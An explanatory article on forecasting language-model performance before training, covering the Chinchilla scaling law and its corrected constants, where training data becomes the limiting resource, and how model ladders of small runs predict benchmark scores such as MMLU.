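# Predicting a language model's task performance before training, and finding where data becomes the limit

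## What is predicted, and from what

Performance prediction for language models means estimating, before a large model is trained, how well it will do at a given task. A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers can typically afford to train the largest models only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues noted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Before committing the budget, a developer wants to know what the model will be able to do, and whether the money would be better spent on a larger model or on more and better training text.

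The usual method is to train a series of small models, fit an equation called a scaling law to their results, and extend it to the size of the planned model. OpenAI made predictable scaling a stated aim of its GPT-4 project. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) write in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that economists and governments can also use such forecasts, since decisions on regulation, taxation and safety depend on what future models can do.

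### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

Training begins with pre-training, which adjusts the network to predict each next token in a very large body of text. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, so a token there averaged about 0.7 words. Each pass over the dataset is an epoch. D is the number of tokens in training, counted with repeats, so two epochs over one billion tokens make D two billion.

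A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The models in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion.

Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is roughly 6 × N × D. For each token, the network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

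Loss is the average error in predicting the next token, usually measured on text kept out of training, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.30, and one in a hundred gives 4.61. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

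Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. A developer may fine-tune the model on sample conversations so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions. They may also use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce reasoning that leads to correct answers in mathematics.

### From loss to a task score

A task score is the accuracy or pass rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. MMLU, one of the best known, has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects.

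Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe how software commonly scores a multiple-choice test. It takes the probability the model gives to each option as a continuation of the question, discards all other continuations, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, which earns one point if correct and none otherwise. Accuracy is the average score over all questions.

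A model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so 30% on MMLU is a poor score, only five points above chance. Hoffmann and colleagues list MMLU scores of 34.5% for the average human rater and 89.8% for human experts. On tests where the model must write out an answer, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, guessing scores close to zero.

### The Chinchilla equation

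The standard scaling law for loss comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models at DeepMind and named the equation's best-known product Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, however large, because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. The second term, A/N^α, is the loss added when the model is too small to learn all the patterns in the text. The third, B/D^β, is the loss added when there is too little text to learn them from. The coefficients A and B set how large each term is, and the exponents α and β set how fast it shrinks. A researcher estimates all five constants from small training runs, then puts in the N and D of the planned run to get its expected loss.

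The constants in the original publication were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the equation. They traced the errors to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. Their refitted values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these exponents, doubling N reduces the second term by about 21%, and doubling D reduces the third by about 22%.

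Chinchilla and Gopher, an older DeepMind model, illustrate the terms. The losses and terms below are calculated from the corrected constants, while Hoffmann and colleagues measured the MMLU scores.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Model-size term | 0.050 | 0.081 |
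| Data term | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Expected loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, so its model-size term is higher, but its data term is lower by a larger amount. The two runs also differed slightly in their optimiser and data mix, so the comparison is not a pure test of the equation. The expected losses differ by under 0.03 and the MMLU scores by 7.6 points, but the equation does not give a way to convert a difference in loss into a difference in MMLU score.

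### Compute-optimal training

For a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, doubling the parameters halves the tokens. Compute-optimal training uses the N and D that give the lowest loss for a given C. Substituting D = C/6N into the loss equation and minimising over N shows that the model-size term multiplied by α must equal the data term multiplied by β. These two products are almost equal for Chinchilla, at 0.028 each, but far from equal for Gopher, at 0.018 and 0.048.

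The best N then grows as C raised to the power β/(α + β), which is 0.51 with the corrected constants. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at nearly the same rate, with the ratio staying close to 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also found near-equal growth with two other methods. The first recorded the lowest loss that any model size had achieved at each level of compute. The second fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes within each, and found the size with the lowest loss.

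The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well against errors in the inputs. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever counts are used in the fit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will often train a small model on far more tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run.

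### History: 2017 to 2022

The early work on scaling laws is now mainly of historical interest, though its terms are still in use. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, 2017) studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team cut each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best model at each size. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, much shallower than the −0.5 or −1 that theory had suggested. Better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. The team also described a region of very small datasets where models do no better than guessing, and expected error to level off at an irreducible floor on very large ones.

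Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, brought the method to transformers, the network design behind current language models. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5% when nothing else limited performance. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3, Gopher and the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

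Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that advice. They attributed the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments smaller as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for every run, which made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length, and so understated how well a model could do with less data. Later work also pointed to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. In a direct comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model chosen by the new rule beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model chosen by the old one. Chinchilla was the only full-scale test of the new rule. Hoffmann and colleagues had just two comparable runs at that scale, and they saw signs that their rule might still give models that are too large.

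### Why loss is easier to forecast than a task score

Loss moves a little with every improvement in the model, and even a tiny model has a loss worth measuring. Accuracy has neither property.

Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 2% and one wrong answer 3%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The loss on the right answer has fallen by 0.69, a large improvement, but the score on the question is still zero. The score depends on how probability shifts among a few particular wrong answers, which the loss on the right answer does not measure. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. After they rescaled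 the probabilities over the available options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and converting the probabilities to accuracy weakened the relation further.

Hard tasks add a second problem, because small models score near zero on them, so there is no trend to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested models of increasing compute on GSM8K. Accuracy stayed at the noise floor until 10²² FLOP. The largest model, at 10²³ FLOP, reached 25.9%, and a conventional scaling law fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP missed that figure by 13 percentage points. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists other irregular patterns, in which abilities appear abruptly, scores fall as models grow, or scores fall and then recover.

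A direct forecast predicts the task score from N, D or compute, as in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). A two-step forecast first predicts a loss, then converts it into a score using the relation between loss and score in smaller models.

Researchers disagree about how far the second step can be trusted. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with identical pre-training loss but substantially different task results, and translation systems whose output got worse while their loss kept falling. In contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching the data, all fell on a single curve from loss to performance. However, that result uses averages over groups of benchmarks, and for the hardest ones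 it uses loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. *Small-Scale Experiments* partly reconciles these findings by citing work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that loss tracks ability across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. That condition isn't met when a developer is choosing between datasets.

### What "data quality" has meant

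The D in the Chinchilla equation is just the number of training tokens. A billion tokens of encyclopedia articles and a billion tokens of spam give the same D, so any difference in their effect on loss has to show up in the fitted constants.

The oldest sense of quality is freedom from noise. Hestness and colleagues named mislabelled examples as a likely cause of error that more data cannot remove. In web text, the noise is spam, garbled pages and menus, and developers filter it out using whatever signs of quality are available. Kaplan and colleagues kept only pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three "karma" points, which they took as a sign that someone had found the pages interesting or useful.

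A model learns less from a text the tenth time it sees it than the first, even if the text is clean. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Chinchilla equation assumes every token is new. But developers who run short of text often repeat it on purpose, and Chinchilla's own training went over Wikipedia 3.4 times.

Quality can also mean coverage, the range of subjects, languages and kinds of writing in the data. Chinchilla's mix was 45% from its main web collection, 30% books and 4% from the code site GitHub. A narrower meaning is fit to the task, which depends on what the developer wants to test. Kaplan and colleagues found that models had a higher loss on text unlike their training data, and that this gap stayed roughly constant as the models improved on both kinds of text. Because of this gap, developers now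 often add collections of mathematics or code late in pre-training. Lovelace and colleagues note that such collections are often orders of magnitude smaller than the amount of data the compute budget would allow.

Synthetic text, which language models write, complicates all of these meanings. Developers trained the Phi series of small models on textbook-style text from larger models. Such text can be clean, varied and close to the task, and its supply depends mainly on compute, but developers still have to run experiments to find out how much a model learns from each token.

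Researchers put such different properties on one scale by estimating a dataset's effective data, the amount of fresh, reference-quality text that would have the same effect. If 10 billion filtered tokens lower the loss as much as 15 billion unfiltered reference tokens, the effective data is 15 billion tokens. Quality may also change the best way to divide a budget between model size and data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues (2024) that better data call for fewer tokens per parameter.

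## Where the standard equation places the data limit

A developer who has chosen a model size still has to decide how much text to train it on. The Chinchilla equation estimates the data limit for a given model size and training recipe. This limit is the number of training tokens above which increasing the parameters by some percentage starts to lower the loss more than increasing the data by the same percentage.

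### Deriving the limit

The equation is L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. A 1% increase in N shrinks the model-size term by about α%, so it lowers the loss by 0.01 × αA/N^α. A 1% increase in D lowers the loss by 0.01 × βB/D^β. At the limit the two gains are equal:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving for D gives the number of tokens:

D = (βB / (αA))^(1/β) × N^(α/β)

The point of equal returns is also the compute-optimal point, because training compute is 6ND, so 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens raise compute by the same amount. Training at this point is the cheapest way to reach a given loss only when training compute is the whole cost, which is not the case when text is expensive to collect, for example.

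### A 7-billion-parameter model

With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, αA is 0.3478 × 482.01, or 167.6. For 7 billion parameters, N^α is about 2,655, so the left side of the condition is 167.6 / 2,655, or 0.0631. On the right side, βB is 762.9, so D^β must be about 12,080. Raising 12,080 to the power 1/0.3658 gives D, which is 144 billion tokens.

The constants in the original article give a limit more than three times as high. Besiroglu and colleagues also found more precise values for the original exponents in comments in the article's source file, and these give a limit between the two.

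| Constants | A | α | B | β | Limit at 7 billion parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 468 billion | 67 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 296 billion | 42 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 144 billion | 21 |

The lowest figure is the most credible because the refitted equation roughly matches Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods, which did not use the equation. For a 10-billion-parameter model, those methods gave 205 and 220 billion tokens, the refitted equation gives 203 billion, and their own fit of the equation gave 410 billion. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) separately refits the same runs, finds nearly the same constants as the replication, and puts the limit for a 7-billion-parameter model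 at 142 billion tokens.

The limit grows as N^(α/β), where the exponent is 1.21 with the published constants and 0.95 with the refitted ones, so the gap between the fits widens with model size. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the limit is 7.7 trillion tokens with the published constants and 1.3 trillion with the refitted ones.

### Why two fits to the same experiments differ threefold

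Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 explains the increase from 296 to 468 billion. The equation raises D to the power β, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the rounded exponent makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. Solving for the limit then raises this factor of about 1.13 to the power 1/β, or about 3.6, which makes the limit more than 50% too large.

The rest comes from the fitting program, which adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the fit no longer improves noticeably. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their training runs instead of adding them up. This made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. The same fault gave them an implausibly narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that sets how the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that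 such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and the original team probably had fewer than 500.

By eye, the original constants fit the runs almost as well as the new ones once they are corrected for rounding, but they still give a limit twice as high. The runs only measure total loss, while the limit depends on how the fit divides that loss among three terms. A fit with a small error in total loss can therefore have a large error in the limit. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the unrounded original constants give a loss of 2.18 and the refitted ones 2.20. But the original fit attributes 0.30 of the loss to lack of data, and the refit attributes only 0.20. The refit assigns most of the difference to E.

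### How firmly the runs fix the constants

Even a correct fitting program leaves considerable uncertainty. A larger B can offset a larger β over the range of the experiments, just as A varies together with α in the fits by Lovelace and colleagues. The standard error on the refitted B is 1,293, more than half of B. When Besiroglu and colleagues added back five outlying runs, B rose to 12,530, but the best ratio moved only from about 20 tokens per parameter to 25.6. Still, they found that for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the data were consistent with ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

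In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other constants that matched each of four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla reconstruction, at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the most extreme of these fits to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. These are worst cases. The uncertainty should be far smaller for the 7-billion-parameter example, because its limit of 144 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, only twice the largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' nine fixed budgets.

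The fit also depends on the choice of runs. If N and D rise together across the runs, the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, in fits to Wikipedia text, A was 4.26 million when N and D were collinear and 239 when they weren't.

Some errors in the parameter counts change α, and so change how quickly the data limit rises with model size. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately distorted the counts in the Chinchilla data and refitted the equation. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed A but not α. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, gave values of α from 0.199 to 0.481. Leaving out the parameters that encode the vocabulary is an error of this second kind, because they make up a larger share of a small model.

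The formula may also be too simple. It uses one data exponent, β, for all models, but when *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted each model size separately, the exponent mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. More flexible statistical methods also predicted the Chinchilla losses better than the formula did. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which the benefit of more data depends on model size. On one large set of runs, its error when extrapolating to more data was 0.88, against 1.98 for the Chinchilla form. Such a law still has a data limit, but the expression for D above no longer gives it.

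The constants also depend on the dataset. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists β/α ratios of 0.82, 1.10 and 1.37 for three datasets used by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. With these ratios, making a model ten times larger would raise the limit by factors of about 17, 8 and 5. The quality of the text can therefore change the limit. The figure of 144 billion tokens is an estimate for Hoffmann and colleagues' data and training recipe, and the limit may differ for other 7-billion-parameter models.

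### Three meanings of "inflection point"

The Chinchilla equation has no inflection point in the mathematical sense, which is where a curve changes from bending one way to bending the other. As D grows, the loss keeps falling, but each added token lowers it by less than the last. People sometimes call the data limit an inflection point, but they also use the phrase for a bend in a loss curve and for the middle of an S-shaped accuracy curve.

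**The line of equal returns.** For each N, the data limit is a single value of D, and these values form a line. Nothing abrupt happens when training crosses it. The table shows how much the refitted equation predicts the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model will fall if the developer doubles either N or D.

| Training tokens | Fall in loss from doubling N | Fall in loss from doubling D |
|---|---|---|
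| 14 billion | 0.039 | 0.090 |
| 72 billion | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| 144 billion | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 288 billion | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| 1.44 trillion | 0.039 | 0.017 |

Within a factor of two of the limit, the two choices differ by only about 0.01 in loss. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeating a run with a different random seed changes the loss by roughly 0.02, so a single pair of runs couldn't reliably show which side of the limit a model was on. More data still helps beyond the limit, so it can be worth training a small model on ten times as much data as the limit.

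Some measured loss curves depart from a smooth power law for reasons that may have nothing to do with data. Kaplan and colleagues found a conspicuous lump near 10¹⁵ FLOP in their plot of the best loss at each level of compute, where one-layer networks gave way to two-layer networks. They left the one-layer networks out of their fit. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a gentler curvature in the same kind of plot. Their smallest, middle and largest runs gave different trends, which suggested that the best model for a very large compute budget is smaller, and trained on more tokens, than the equation predicts.

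Other bends come from too little data or too little training. The five outlying Chinchilla runs had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute, and each had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain these outliers. In a different analysis of the Chinchilla runs, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also leaves out those with the fewest tokens, arguing that they had not trained long enough to reach the power law. Kaplan and colleagues found a clearer case when they trained increasingly large models on a small fixed dataset. The loss stopped falling as the models grew, and more data removed this plateau. To attribute a bend to data, researchers need a comparison like this one, in which only the data change.

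**The middle of an S-shaped accuracy curve.** Accuracy on a multiple-choice test starts near chance and can't go above 100%. If it rises from one to the other as the loss falls, it will often be steepest somewhere in the middle. That midpoint depends on the difficulty of the questions and gives no information by itself about data. Suppose a model reaches the midpoint of some test at a loss of 2.17. According to the refitted equation, three quite different models would have that loss:

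| Parameters | Training tokens | Data limit for that size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 490 billion | 65 billion |
| 7 billion | 144 billion | 144 billion |
| 70 billion | 41 billion | 1.3 trillion |

If accuracy depended only on loss, all three models would be at the same steep point of the accuracy curve. But the 3-billion-parameter model would gain more from added parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter model would gain far more from added data, so we can't tell from the curve's shape whether parameters or data limit a model more.

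### When data or model size governs the error

The Chinchilla equation describes a pattern without explaining it. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) proposed a theory in which the loss depends mainly on whichever is scarce, model size or training data, and the other adds only a small correction.

Bahri and colleagues start from the idea that real data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. A photograph may have thousands of pixels, but photographs of a turning cup vary in only a few ways. Mathematicians call such a smooth, lower-dimensional region a manifold, and d is its number of dimensions. A trained network learns the right answers at the training examples and fills in the gaps between them. Halving the typical distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples. The loss therefore falls as a power of the amount of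 data, D, with an exponent proportional to 1/d. The same reasoning applies to parameters, because adding more lets the network divide the manifold into smaller pieces. Bahri and colleagues call this resolution-limited scaling.

Adding more of the plentiful resource has a different effect. If a model has few parameters and a great deal of data, more data mostly removes the random variation that comes from having one particular training set and not another. This variation shrinks in proportion to 1/D, towards a floor that the size of the model sets. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling. The two resources and two kinds of scaling give four cases:

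| Situation | Resource increased | How the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Data scarce, model very large | Data | As D^(−α), with α proportional to 1/d |
| Data scarce, model very large | Width of the network | As 1/width, towards a floor set by the data |
| Model small, data plentiful | Parameters | As N^(−α), with α proportional to 1/d |
| Model small, data plentiful | Data | As 1/D, towards a floor set by the model |

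*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) gives a cleaner description for linear models. Either data or model size is always the bottleneck, and the bottleneck has the resolution-limited exponent while the other resource has the variance-limited exponent. The data limit is then the region where the bottleneck shifts from data to model size.

The experiments support the variance-limited half of the theory best. Bahri and colleagues trained small networks on several image datasets and found exponents close to the predicted value of 1. To test the resolution-limited half, they trained networks on artificial data generated by another network, so they could set the dimension d directly. For inputs of two to nine dimensions, the exponents closely matched the prediction of 4/d. The relationship was less clear on real images. Adding noise to the images changed the exponent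 a lot, but merging the categories into broader ones did not, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task. If 4/d held for text, the refitted β of 0.366 would imply about 11 dimensions, but the image results give little reason to trust that number.

The theory differs from language-model training in several ways. Its resolution-limited proofs assume a smooth target function and a network that fits every training example exactly, with zero loss. A language model can't reach zero loss on text, and one trained on its data only once doesn't fit every token. In the Chinchilla setting, fewer tokens also mean fewer training steps. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their data term as the extra loss from stopping after a single pass, so it combines the effects of too little text and too little training. Their β of roughly a third also applies when they hold N fixed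 and increase D, where the variance-limited argument implies it should eventually be 1.

Researchers haven't settled on an explanation of the exponents either. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies at least three competing explanations of resolution-limited scaling, including the manifold argument. According to *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), it remains unclear how such theories apply to large language models. The theory gives good reason to expect a gradual change from one bottleneck to the other, but a developer can't use it to find where the change happens for a particular model.

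### Kaplan and colleagues' condition for avoiding overfitting

Overfitting happens when a network learns accidental details of its training set, so that its loss on new text stops improving or gets worse. Kaplan and colleagues asked how large a dataset has to be to keep this small. They trained each model on a fixed dataset, repeated it as often as needed, and stopped when the loss on test text stopped falling. D here means unique tokens. Their equation combines the two resources inside one bracket:

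L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

The fitted values are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. Kaplan and colleagues chose this form of the equation partly so that the penalty for limited data would shrink as 1/D on very large datasets, but they described that reasoning as speculative and relied mainly on the quality of the fit. Bahri and colleagues later called this 1/D behaviour variance-limited.

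They then compared the loss on a limited dataset with the loss on an unlimited one. Taking the random-seed variation of about 0.02 as the acceptable penalty, they obtained this condition:

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

A model eight times larger therefore needs only about five times as much unique text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the condition gives about 96 billion unique tokens.

This figure is close to the 144 billion of the refitted Chinchilla equation, but the two measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues' condition gives the amount of unique text at which a model that can train for as long as it needs does almost as well as it would with unlimited text. Finding the data limit means comparing the gain from more data with the gain from more parameters. Applying that comparison to Kaplan and colleagues' equation gives a limit of only about 29 billion unique tokens. Between 29 and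 96 billion tokens, more text would still noticeably reduce overfitting, but a larger model would reduce the loss more.

The 96 billion figure is also a long extrapolation from experiments with at most 1.5 billion parameters and about 22 billion tokens. The equation fitted poorly on the smallest datasets, of about 20 million tokens. To reduce overfitting, Kaplan and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They set it at 10% for every model instead of tuning it, and with better tuning a model might need less unique text. Their equation also has no E, so its predicted loss falls toward zero as parameters and data increase, though they acknowledged that the trend must eventually level off.

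## Training small models to predict a large model's task score

The loss equations help a developer divide a budget between parameters and data, but they don't predict the finished model's task score. Researchers disagree about whether a direct or a two-step forecast of that score is more accurate.

### Early forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI published an early forecast of this kind in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models, with up to 1,000 times less compute, and extended it to predict GPT-4's mean log pass rate on problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. This metric is the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over the problems.

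If a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 40%, the ordinary average pass rate is 25%, but this average, converted back from logarithms, is 20%. Doubling the pass rate on either problem raises the log average by the same amount, so progress on hard problems shows up earlier. OpenAI also noted that results on a single problem can get worse as models grow, even when the average improves smoothly.

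In 2024, Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark accuracy in two steps. It related training compute to the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, point out that Meta did this for only one benchmark, the science questions of ARC-Challenge. They also estimate that earlier task forecasts used 5% or more of the target model's compute, on top of the many small runs needed to find compute-optimal models. They aimed to forecast several benchmarks separately and with less compute.

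### Model ladders

A model ladder is a fixed set of small models that a developer trains only to make forecasts. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models, using four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters) and training each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They used these models to predict the task scores of two larger models from the openly released OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

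Training the ladder of small models took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 3.2% of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter target, 1.3% of that for the larger target, and just under 1% of the total for both.

The small models shared the targets' architecture and data mix, and each had a learning-rate schedule matched to the length of its training run. This avoided the mismatch that had distorted Kaplan and colleagues' results. The smaller target's main run had the same mismatch, because it stopped at 3.9 trillion tokens on a schedule meant for 5 trillion. To correct this, the team trained it on another 50 billion tokens while quickly lowering the learning rate.

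Bhagia and colleagues use what they call task loss as an intermediate step in the forecast. They give a model a question followed by the correct answer, take the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to that answer, and divide by the answer's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the result depend less on how the tokenizer splits words.

To predict task loss, they fit an equation of the Chinchilla form, with separate constants for each benchmark. They use the 16 finished models and average the loss over the last five checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) of each run. On the small models themselves, the fitted losses were off by 0.2% to 1.2% on average, depending on the benchmark.

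A second equation converts task loss into accuracy:

Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The constant b, usually 100%, is the accuracy a model approaches as its loss becomes very low. The constant a is negative, and a + b is the accuracy of a very weak model, which is close to chance. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

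Bhagia and colleagues could fit this curve to far more data, because each checkpoint saved during training has both a loss and an accuracy. They used about 1,400 checkpoints, after discarding the noisy first tenth of each run and smoothing the rest. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, which kept the curve sensible on tests where the small models did badly.

### An MMLU forecast worked through

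For MMLU, the published equations are:

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

Acc = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

For the 7-billion-parameter target, N is 6.89 billion and D is 3.95 trillion. The model-size term is 0.208 and the data term is 0.095, which gives a task loss of 0.753. This is 0.133 above the midpoint of the accuracy curve. Multiplying by −4.83 gives −0.641, and e^(−0.641) is 0.527. Dividing 0.74 by 1.527 gives 0.485, so the forecast accuracy is 51.5%. The same calculation for four of the models shows how far the forecast extrapolates.

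| Parameters | Training tokens | Task loss from the equation | MMLU accuracy from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 1.43 | 27.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.94 | 39.0% |
| 7 billion (target) | 3.95 trillion | 0.75 | 51.5% |
| 13 billion (target) | 5 trillion | 0.72 | 54.3% |

The smallest model scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but its loss still helps to estimate the constants of the loss equation.

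The smaller target actually scored about 49%, judging by the errors that Bhagia and colleagues report, and their forecast missed it by 0.6 points. Most of the gap between their forecast and the 51.5% above probably comes from rounding. An exponent printed as 0.23 could be anything from 0.225 to 0.235, which changes the model-size term by about 12% either way and the forecast by about 2 points. Anyone reusing a published task forecast therefore needs the unrounded constants, as with the Chinchilla equation.

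### How accurate the ladder was

Bhagia and colleagues forecast accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. PIQA covers physical common sense, Social IQa covers social situations, and CommonsenseQA covers general common sense. OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests cover science. The team also tried replacing task loss with the loss on C4, a large collection of web text. The table gives the errors in percentage points of accuracy.

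| Benchmark | Questions | 7B, task loss | 13B, task loss | 7B, web-text loss | 13B, web-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
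| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

With task loss, predictions were off by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. They were within about 2 points on four benchmarks but off by 8 to 11 on the two ARC tests. An error that large would hide the difference between the two target models on MMLU, which is several times smaller.

Web-text loss had a lower average error on both targets, about 2 points on the smaller one, mainly because it did much better on ARC. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as the default. It was more accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag, whose scores vary least by chance because they have the most questions. They also doubt that web-text loss would track performance on tasks in unfamiliar subjects. The choice is hard to make in advance because they compared the options by their errors on the two targets, which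 a developer can't measure before training.

The ARC-Challenge forecast was 16.9% too low because errors in both equations lowered it. The loss equation put the target's task loss 7.0% too high, and the accuracy curve was 7.6% too low even when given the true loss. On Social IQa, errors of 4.3% and 4.7% partly cancelled and left a final error of only 2.0%, so a good final forecast is weak evidence that both equations are right.

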